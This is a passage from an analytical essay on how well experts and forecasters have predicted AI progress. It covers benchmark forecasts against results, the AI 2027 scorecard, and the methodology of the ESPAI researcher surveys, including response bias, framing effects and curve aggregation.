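The researchers in the ESPAI surveys also underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in around 2027, and in 2023 they said 2025. AI could perhaps do it by then, and certainly could by 2024.

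At the end of 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score that AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

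A reader's comment on the institute's post makes this look less dramatic. The test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, about three more than the experts' forecast of 14% implied. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

In April and May 2026, the LEAP survey covered forecasts of AI time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it can complete four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the research organisation METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model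 on 8 May. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Examples like these can exaggerate how often forecasters expect progress to be too slow. When a survey asks for the dates of many future milestones, the milestones reached early can be scored first, while forecasts that are too early can't be shown wrong until their dates pass. The results available after two or three years will therefore be mostly forecasts that were too slow, even if the respondents were unbiased. This affects the Python and LiveCodeBench examples more than the XPT results in the table, because the XPT questions had fixed dates.

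### Forecasters who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress during 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so their views were much closer to the forums' than to those of most published researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

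| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. They were too high on one benchmark, clearly too low on two and nearly exact on the others, so they don't show the consistent bias one might expect from people who think HLMI is close. But these forecasters had an easier task than those in the XPT, because they were looking one year ahead instead of about three, and some of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%.

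Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the overestimate on SWE-bench. Epoch AI thought that only 5 to 10% of its problems were faulty. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

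The same forecasters did worse on questions about things other than the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For most benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, which is fairly close to 80%, but for revenue only 58% did. Although over a hundred people gave ranges for each question, they were all forecasting the same result, so a single surprise could make most of them wrong together. Many more questions would be needed to show that they are well calibrated.

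*AI 2027* more clearly overestimated the speed of progress. The scenario is a fair test of at least Daniel Kokotajlo's views, since its timeline was close to his median when writing began, according to Eli Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the speed of real progress with the speed in its scenario, so a score of 0.5 would mean that reality moved half as fast. It estimated about 0.65 overall. At that rate, a change takes roughly 50% longer than predicted.

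SWE-bench was one of the worst misses. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than predicted, though its revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The forecasters graded most of their descriptive predictions as on pace, including that AI assistants would be impressive in demonstrations but often unreliable and would struggle to attract widespread use.

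The figure of 0.65 depends heavily on the averaging method. It is an average across categories such as revenue and computing power. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but computing power then dominates because it accounts for seven of the 15 predictions. The grade for METR's time horizons also depends on the baseline. AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

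In a later update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out bad misses. The project called its section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects or made the national push for computing power that the section described. The project deserves credit for publishing predictions specific enough to fail and then grading them, but independent grading would be better.

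Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes a lot to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he wrote in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. The exceptions include American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he expected in mid-2024, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which he expected in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come.

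This is probably the best public record anyone has for forecasting AI several years ahead. It is easy to overrate, though, because Alexander helped write AI 2027 and because people remember the post for having done well. Other people made predictions in 2021 that nobody reads any more. If a hundred people had guessed at random, one of them might look impressive by now.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in AI forecasting, came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. Even so, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. In January 2026 she forecast the length of tasks AI would be able to complete that year, and by early March her number already looked too low to her, as she explains in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Her errors went in both directions, which is a better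 sign than if they had all gone one way.

Leaders of AI companies have a worse record on dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that September, most programmers were still writing far more than a tenth of their code themselves. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress, and guesses that their predictions may be only a few years too early.

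Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, but gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The forecast of AGI by 2027 in the essay *Situational Awareness* is also unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four have no verdict yet.

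Grades like "on track" can easily be too generous. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, three misses and five partial hits among ten forecasts from the previous year, and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. The success rate is 20% if the partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

### From test scores to the date of AGI

The people who follow AI most closely therefore seem to have some skill at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. The XPT's forecasters, looking further ahead, badly underestimated the scores. Underestimating benchmark scores doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster also expects AGI too late.

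Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AI to pass a certain set of tests in 2036 and to reach AGI in 2066. AI then passes the tests in 2031, five years early. If she thinks the remaining 30 years of work have little to do with what the tests measure, she should move her AGI forecast only to 2061. If she thinks the result shows that everything in AI takes half as long as she believed, she should move it to 2046. She can't determine from the test scores alone which correction is right.

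The AI Futures Project uses its grades of AI 2027's predictions to revise its dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which AI 2027 placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then shifts this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. This is reasonable if the things the project measured are steps towards superintelligence, but a sceptic who doubts that will find the grades irrelevant, however accurate they are.

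People with very different timelines may agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who argues that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmarks have to do with AGI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results gave almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

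Hadshar's summary of the XPT's AI forecasts quotes one team that noted AI had often beaten expert predictions in particular fields, but added that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". This is a good reason for caution, but a forecaster who repeats it after every surprise and never changes her predicted date for AGI has made her forecast impossible to test until AGI arrives.

The surprises should move her date somewhat, because early successes are more likely if AGI is near than if it is far. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2040, or odds of 1:4. If she thinks an early olympiad gold is three times as likely if AGI comes by 2040 than if it doesn't, the odds become 3:4 and her probability rises to 43%. If she thinks it is only 1.5 times as likely, her probability rises to 27%. She should choose that ratio before she sees the result, if she can, because afterwards she could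 easily pick one that leaves her opinion unchanged.

She also has to avoid counting the same surprise several times. The results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, and this probably explains most of all four. Treating them as four independent results, each 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near, would raise her probability from 20% to 56%. If the faster progress explains them completely, she should count them as one result, which would raise it only to 27%.

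The XPT's short-range results give little help in deciding which forecasters to trust on long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including existential risk. The most accurate participants did not share a view that a newcomer could adopt. The comparison covered opinions about risk rather than AGI dates, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so it does not rule out a connection between short-range accuracy and timelines. But the XPT can't be cited as proof that good short-range forecasters have a particular timeline.

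The superforecasters' AGI dates from 2022 still deserve less weight than they did at the time. Those forecasters were the most surprised by the next three years of AI progress, and many of their reasons for expecting AGI late presumably depended on slower progress. According to Hadshar, their median date for an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. In LEAP's 2026 survey, which used a different and more demanding definition of AGI, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date than experts did.

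The XPT will provide a longer-range test in 2030. One of its questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. The result will favour the domain experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

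## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Most of the evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She has kept the questions almost unchanged, so differences between rounds are unlikely to come from the wording. Grace and colleagues also list eight other surveys of AI experts, conducted between 2009 and 2019.

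### How the survey works

In 2023, AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, researchers who had published at those two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so adding the other venues probably did not change the forecast dates much.

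AI Impacts picks people by where they have published, so nobody can volunteer. People who volunteer for AI surveys tend to be unusually interested in AI, as most of AI Digest's respondents probably were.

AI Impacts also tested whether offering money would raise the response rate. It offered $50, or the same amount for charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most recipients got four reminders over the next eight days.

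Each respondent sees only a randomly assigned part of the questionnaire. In 2023, each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. AI Impacts analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI but only 774 about FAOL. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Some critics wrongly took small answer counts to mean that most people had skipped the question.

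Random assignment makes the answers to different questions comparable. The people who gave dates for HLMI should be much like those who gave dates for FAOL, so the large gap between the two dates can't be due to one group being more sceptical. AI Impacts also randomly chooses whether to ask someone for years or for probabilities, and this choice affects the dates considerably.

Before the survey, AI Impacts had volunteers talk through the questions aloud to find out how they understood them. Even so, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates, or about one in 13, at least once gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. Those answers can't be right, since an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Grace and colleagues excluded them, but it is a little worrying that this many AI researchers made the mistake.

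### The dates

These are the years by which the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of each event:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some sources give 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI, the year AI Impacts originally reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Grace and colleagues explain in their preprint that later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the result by a year.

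Researchers' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which probably explains much of the shift. The change is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities).

Researchers' timelines have moved in both directions since 2016. Their forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and the 2023 forecasts were still later than the 2016 ones for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The dates for FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not both move earlier until after 2022.

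Portfolio (2026) reports that the forecast wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 between the first and last surveys. This is correct, but eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between the surveys. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

From 2022 to 2023, researchers moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier, but their expectations of what AI would do soon changed much less. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year. The two results are compatible, since respondents already expected most tasks within about ten years and had less room to move them earlier.

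The pooled forecast also gave a substantial chance of dates much earlier than the median. In 2023, it gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which begins in less than three months, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that advanced AI is decades away should also mention the chance of HLMI by 2027.

Respondents expected some of the hardest tasks to take about as long as HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better than people. They gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. The second date is three years after their date for HLMI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because people haven't solved those problems either, but few respondents can have meant that machines would surpass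 mathematicians at everything and then need another three years to solve one.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date from something researchers know better, the progress in their own area of AI. Respondents said how long they had worked in the area, t, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, f. At the same speed, the area would reach human level after another

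t(1 − f)/f years.

If someone had worked on speech recognition for five years and thought it had come a fifth of the way, projecting the same rate of progress forward would give 20 more years. The median of these projections was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked directly and far from the 93 they gave for full automation of labor (FAOL).

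This slightly supports the HLMI date over the FAOL date. HLMI requires human-level ability in every area, so it should take as long as the slowest area, not the median one. On the other hand, the formula assumes a constant rate of progress, while 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time working in their area and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first half.

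Individual forecasts of HLMI varied widely, so the pooled dates are not a consensus. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

### What answers from 2024 can show

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Its own survey a year earlier had 2,778 respondents, so AI Impacts is wrong to call this one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

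People kept using the older results during the long wait for publication. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the date from the most recent large survey, although AI Impacts had already collected the answers that would replace it.

The 2042 estimate is almost two years old. Researchers gave it before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and before most of the other surprises described in the previous section. They may well give earlier dates now, but nobody has asked a comparable sample.

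If the HLMI date kept falling by five years a year, it would be in the early 2030s by now. Extending the trend this way assumes that researchers are systematically slow to change their minds, because if they could tell that next year's evidence would make them expect HLMI sooner, they should expect it sooner already. Their record on benchmarks gives some reason to think they are slow, but it doesn't show how many years to subtract.

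Other experts have changed their minds fairly slowly since then. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The question was about impact, so the answers can't be converted into timelines, but they don't suggest that expert opinion has changed dramatically.

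The 2024 answers are still good evidence that the shift toward earlier dates in the 2023 survey was not just brief excitement about ChatGPT. Two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers had not gone back to dates around 2060, and their estimates had moved five years earlier still. This five-year shift is less certain than the 13-year shift before it, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and a different mix of people may have answered.

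### Who answered and who did not

Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A reader objected to the 15% response rate, suspecting that many AI researchers who aren't worried about risks from AI had never opened the survey and would have answered differently.

The objection matters because a large sample does nothing to fix this problem. The survey's forecast is an average, and its respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2047. If the other 85% of the invited researchers would have said 40%, the average for everyone would be

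0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%.

With ten times as many invitations and the same response rate, the error would be just as large.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that ESPAI's 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys with over 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. She also notes that a more recent survey of over 4,000 AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that ESPAI's response rate is no worse than those of similar surveys, but the reader was questioning whether surveys with such low response rates are worth much.

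Her better argument is that most people who didn't respond couldn't have known the survey asked about risk, because the invitation didn't mention it. Of the 18,459 working addresses, only 3,270 led to someone opening the survey, and 492 of those people left without answering anything. The other nonrespondents, about 15,200 people, never saw a question. Of those who started, 95% finished, so respondents did not leave in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction.

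Some people may have recognised AI Impacts or Grace's name and guessed what the survey was about. Grace thinks researchers who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, and she knows of a few people who refused because of their views. She doubts either group is large. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

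Grace's main check on this was to look only at respondents who had thought little or very little about those impacts. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is convincing for the extinction question, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates would also stay the same.

A rough calculation suggests that respondents who took part because of an interest in AI safety would not change the result much. Suppose the 10.3% all took part for that reason and gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2047. For the overall average to be 50%, everyone else must have averaged about 47%, so leaving the 10.3% out would lower the probability by only about three percentage points.

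AI Impacts also found a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. If they made up half of the invitees, they would be about 42% of respondents, and correcting for this would make the forecast about one year earlier. Women were about 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but only about one in ten of the researchers were women.

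Researchers who responded may still differ from those who didn't in ways that AI Impacts couldn't measure. Very busy researchers may ignore every survey, for instance, and $50 probably motivates highly paid researchers less. But I know of no good reason to think that such differences would move the date by decades.

According to Grace and colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. They use this figure to answer the worry that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also weakens the case for deferring to the results. The other respondents had not thought extensively about the question, and the survey takes only about 15 minutes. Hardwig's reason for trusting experts was that they have carried out sustained inquiry, which most of the respondents have done for machine learning but not for AI timelines.

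Other critics object that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 survey, also support work on reducing risks from AI. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in order to become obliged to create it. Goldman would probably still advise a novice to take note of the funders. But AI Impacts registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so a suspicious reader can check the analysis.

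AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 responses to the 2024 survey, or 23%. Grace had criticised the survey of over 4,000 researchers for apparently excluding 20% of its completed responses. She may have had a better reason, since people who had not published at the six venues should not have been in her sample. But if so many invitations went to the wrong people, the response rate among eligible researchers is uncertain, and any similar mistakes in earlier rounds would have put ineligible people in those samples.

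AI Impacts concedes that its sample probably includes too few staff from frontier laboratories, Portfolio reports. It invites people based on their publications, so it would invite a student with one NeurIPS paper but not someone who spent all year training a frontier model and published nothing.

AI Impacts surveys people who publish, so it misses laboratory staff who don't. This differs from non-response bias because the missing staff are never invited, so a higher response rate wouldn't help. Giving more weight to the laboratory staff it does reach would correct for the omission only if those who still publish have similar views to those who don't. The omission probably makes the surveyed dates too late as a picture of the whole field, if the staff agree even partly with their leaders, but nobody knows by how much.

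### Surveys with other samples and definitions

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people who had attended conferences on AGI and the hundred most cited authors in AI. They published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of 549 people, 170 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. For the 29 respondents from the most cited group, the median was 2050.

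The gap between this date and the 2061 of the first ESPAI round is weak evidence that researchers had become much more sceptical by 2016, because the two surveys used different definitions and very different samples. Müller and Bostrom used the term for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace's definition requires a machine that does every task better and more cheaply, which should take longer. Müller and Bostrom's sample also included people who attend AGI conferences, who are more likely than most AI researchers to think AGI is close.

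The most recent large source of dates is LEAP. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI system that anyone could buy. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

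The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. News reports are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but both years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives approximate overall ones:

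| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions and assumes that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

LEAP's experts therefore gave a later date than ESPAI's researchers gave 16 months earlier, even though the event they were asked about looks easier in most respects. It excludes physical work, which would require robots, and it allows AI to cost more than people. But a company must have put the system on sale and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies, and either condition could add some years. The panel also includes economists and others who don't build AI, and they may be more sceptical. It is hard to say how much each of these differences matters, but the comparison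 suggests that the choice of experts and question can easily change the date by more than a decade.

The LEAP experts expect AI to keep improving before then. Their median forecast was that 2030 would be the year an AI could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They seem to think that much more progress will be needed after that before AI can outperform good professionals in every office job.

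Some surveys ask about methods instead of dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The AAAI survey question did not ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the answers as evidence that it is far away. A researcher could think AGI needs a new idea and also expect somebody to have that idea next year. It is hard to tell from the survey alone how many researchers hold both views.

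The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked both when respondents expected AGI and whether it would need a fundamental breakthrough. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. Together that is 66%, or 68 of the 103 respondents. But 54 respondents (52.4%) said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. These two groups add up to 122, so assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people must have said both that AGI would need a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

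Two thirds of Cybernews's respondents expected AGI within five years, much sooner than ESPAI's 2042, but this doesn't show that researchers have moved their forecasts a decade earlier since 2024. Cybernews defined AGI as only having to match a well-trained person, which is much easier than HLMI. It also had only 103 respondents, so even if it had chosen them at random, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about eight percentage points. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that the poll came at a tense time, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears of human extinction, which may have affected who took part and what they said.

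## How wording and aggregation change the surveyed date

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, 2047, from three numbers per respondent. Wording the question differently or averaging the answers differently could have moved the date by decades.

### From three numbers to a curve

AI Impacts gives a random half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks in how many years HLMI will be that likely. It gives the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asks how likely HLMI is within each. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. For most other milestones, the longest period is 50 years. An earlier round used 40 years for HLMI by mistake, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that they could compare the rounds.

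Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve. Suppose Clara, an invented respondent, gives the median answers from 2023: a 10% chance that HLMI arrives within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits the gamma distribution that comes closest to her three points. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so it can match any two points exactly but usually not three. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years, it reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50, slightly below Clara's 90%.

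"Closest" here means the smallest sum of squared errors,

Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ are the respondent's three probabilities and qᵢ are the curve's. Adamczewski found that this rule fits more than 15% of respondents extremely badly. One of them thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The rule treats this as no worse than turning a 50% into a 60%, because both errors are about ten percentage points. But the odds go from 9 to 1 to thousands to one in the first case, and only from 1 to 1 to 3 to 2 in the second. Adamczewski prefers a rule called log loss,

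−Σ[pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)],

which penalises the first error more than 25 times as heavily as the second.

He also replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that always pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the survey's overall forecast. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst errors were at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point. Adamczewski admits he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. He developed the flexible curves, which belong to a paid service, so he had some reason to exaggerate their importance. That makes his finding that they hardly matter easier to believe.

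The last step is to average the curves. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities that the n fitted curves give for that year:

F(y) = [F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)] / n.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few answers of "never" would dominate the mean. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, and three "nevers" among the roughly 390 people who gave years would be enough to produce that. A "never" has much less influence on an average of probabilities, because it adds a zero for every year.

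### Years or probabilities

The two framings ask for points on the same curve, so they should produce the same forecast. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

| | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

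Respondents who gave years thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After fitting and averaging, the first half of the sample put HLMI 17 years away and the second half put it 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two halves equally to get 2047, but it has no evidence that the true date lies between their estimates.

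The framing effect is harder to measure for FAOL. Respondents asked for years gave it a 10% chance within 40 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 10% chance within 50. The gap may be much larger at the 50% level, but AI Impacts didn't ask the second group about anything beyond 50 years. That group's curve is therefore extrapolated after 2073, including at 2116, the published FAOL date.

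The effect also appears for single occupations. Adamczewski looked at when AI will be able to do a retail salesperson's job. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of this happening by 2073 was 90%. Among those who gave years, more than 85% expected the chance to reach 90% before 2073.

AI Impacts (2017) found that workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, also gave later forecasts for AI when asked for the probability of a given date than when asked for a year. It had not seen this bias elsewhere and did not know which framing produced more reliable answers. People asked for a year may stop at the first one that seems realistic, while people given a date may assign it a low probability because they can't picture how AI would get there by then. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't show which answer is better.

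The framing effect does not fully account for the move towards earlier dates. Even the respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, less than the 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022. Because AI Impacts uses both framings in every round, changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the date in any one round.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the 2024 survey. Portfolio reports that the researchers still don't know why.

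Machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at managing a whole job, because deciding what to do next and putting the pieces together are tasks too. The two dates might still differ if combining many tasks over months, as a job may require, takes some further ability. Even then, it is hard to believe that closing the gap would take two generations.

Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the median respondents who gave probabilities put it at 50% within 40 years if nothing disrupts science, but at only 10% within 50 years without that assumption. If disruption alone accounted for this difference, they would have to give science at most about a 20% chance of avoiding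 it, since 20% of 50% is already 10%, and few AI researchers can be that pessimistic.

Respondents may also have thought about physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. Their answers count somewhat against this. Before giving a date for FAOL, they named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common categories were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they would presumably have named more plumbers and electricians.

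More plausibly, some respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake, so busy respondents could easily have made it too.

The order of the questions may also matter. Respondents reached FAOL only after giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming their hard-to-automate job. Picturing a very difficult job may have helped them notice obstacles they would have missed if they had only read the phrase "every task", which would make the FAOL dates more carefully considered. But concentrating on the hardest case may also have made them too pessimistic. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions.

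People mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Inconsistent answers and deference

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one framing, so the wording would have made little difference if most respondents already had a settled AI timeline. Many of them probably worked out an answer on the spot, which fits with how few had thought extensively about the subject. The results don't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers, since each saw only one framing.

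Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. The student choosing a career could not defer completely, in Elga's sense, without knowing which distribution to adopt. Researchers' median chance of full automation within 20 years is 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on which question they were asked. Even the claim that they see a real chance of it within ten years holds only for the question about tasks, because the median answer for occupations was 0%.

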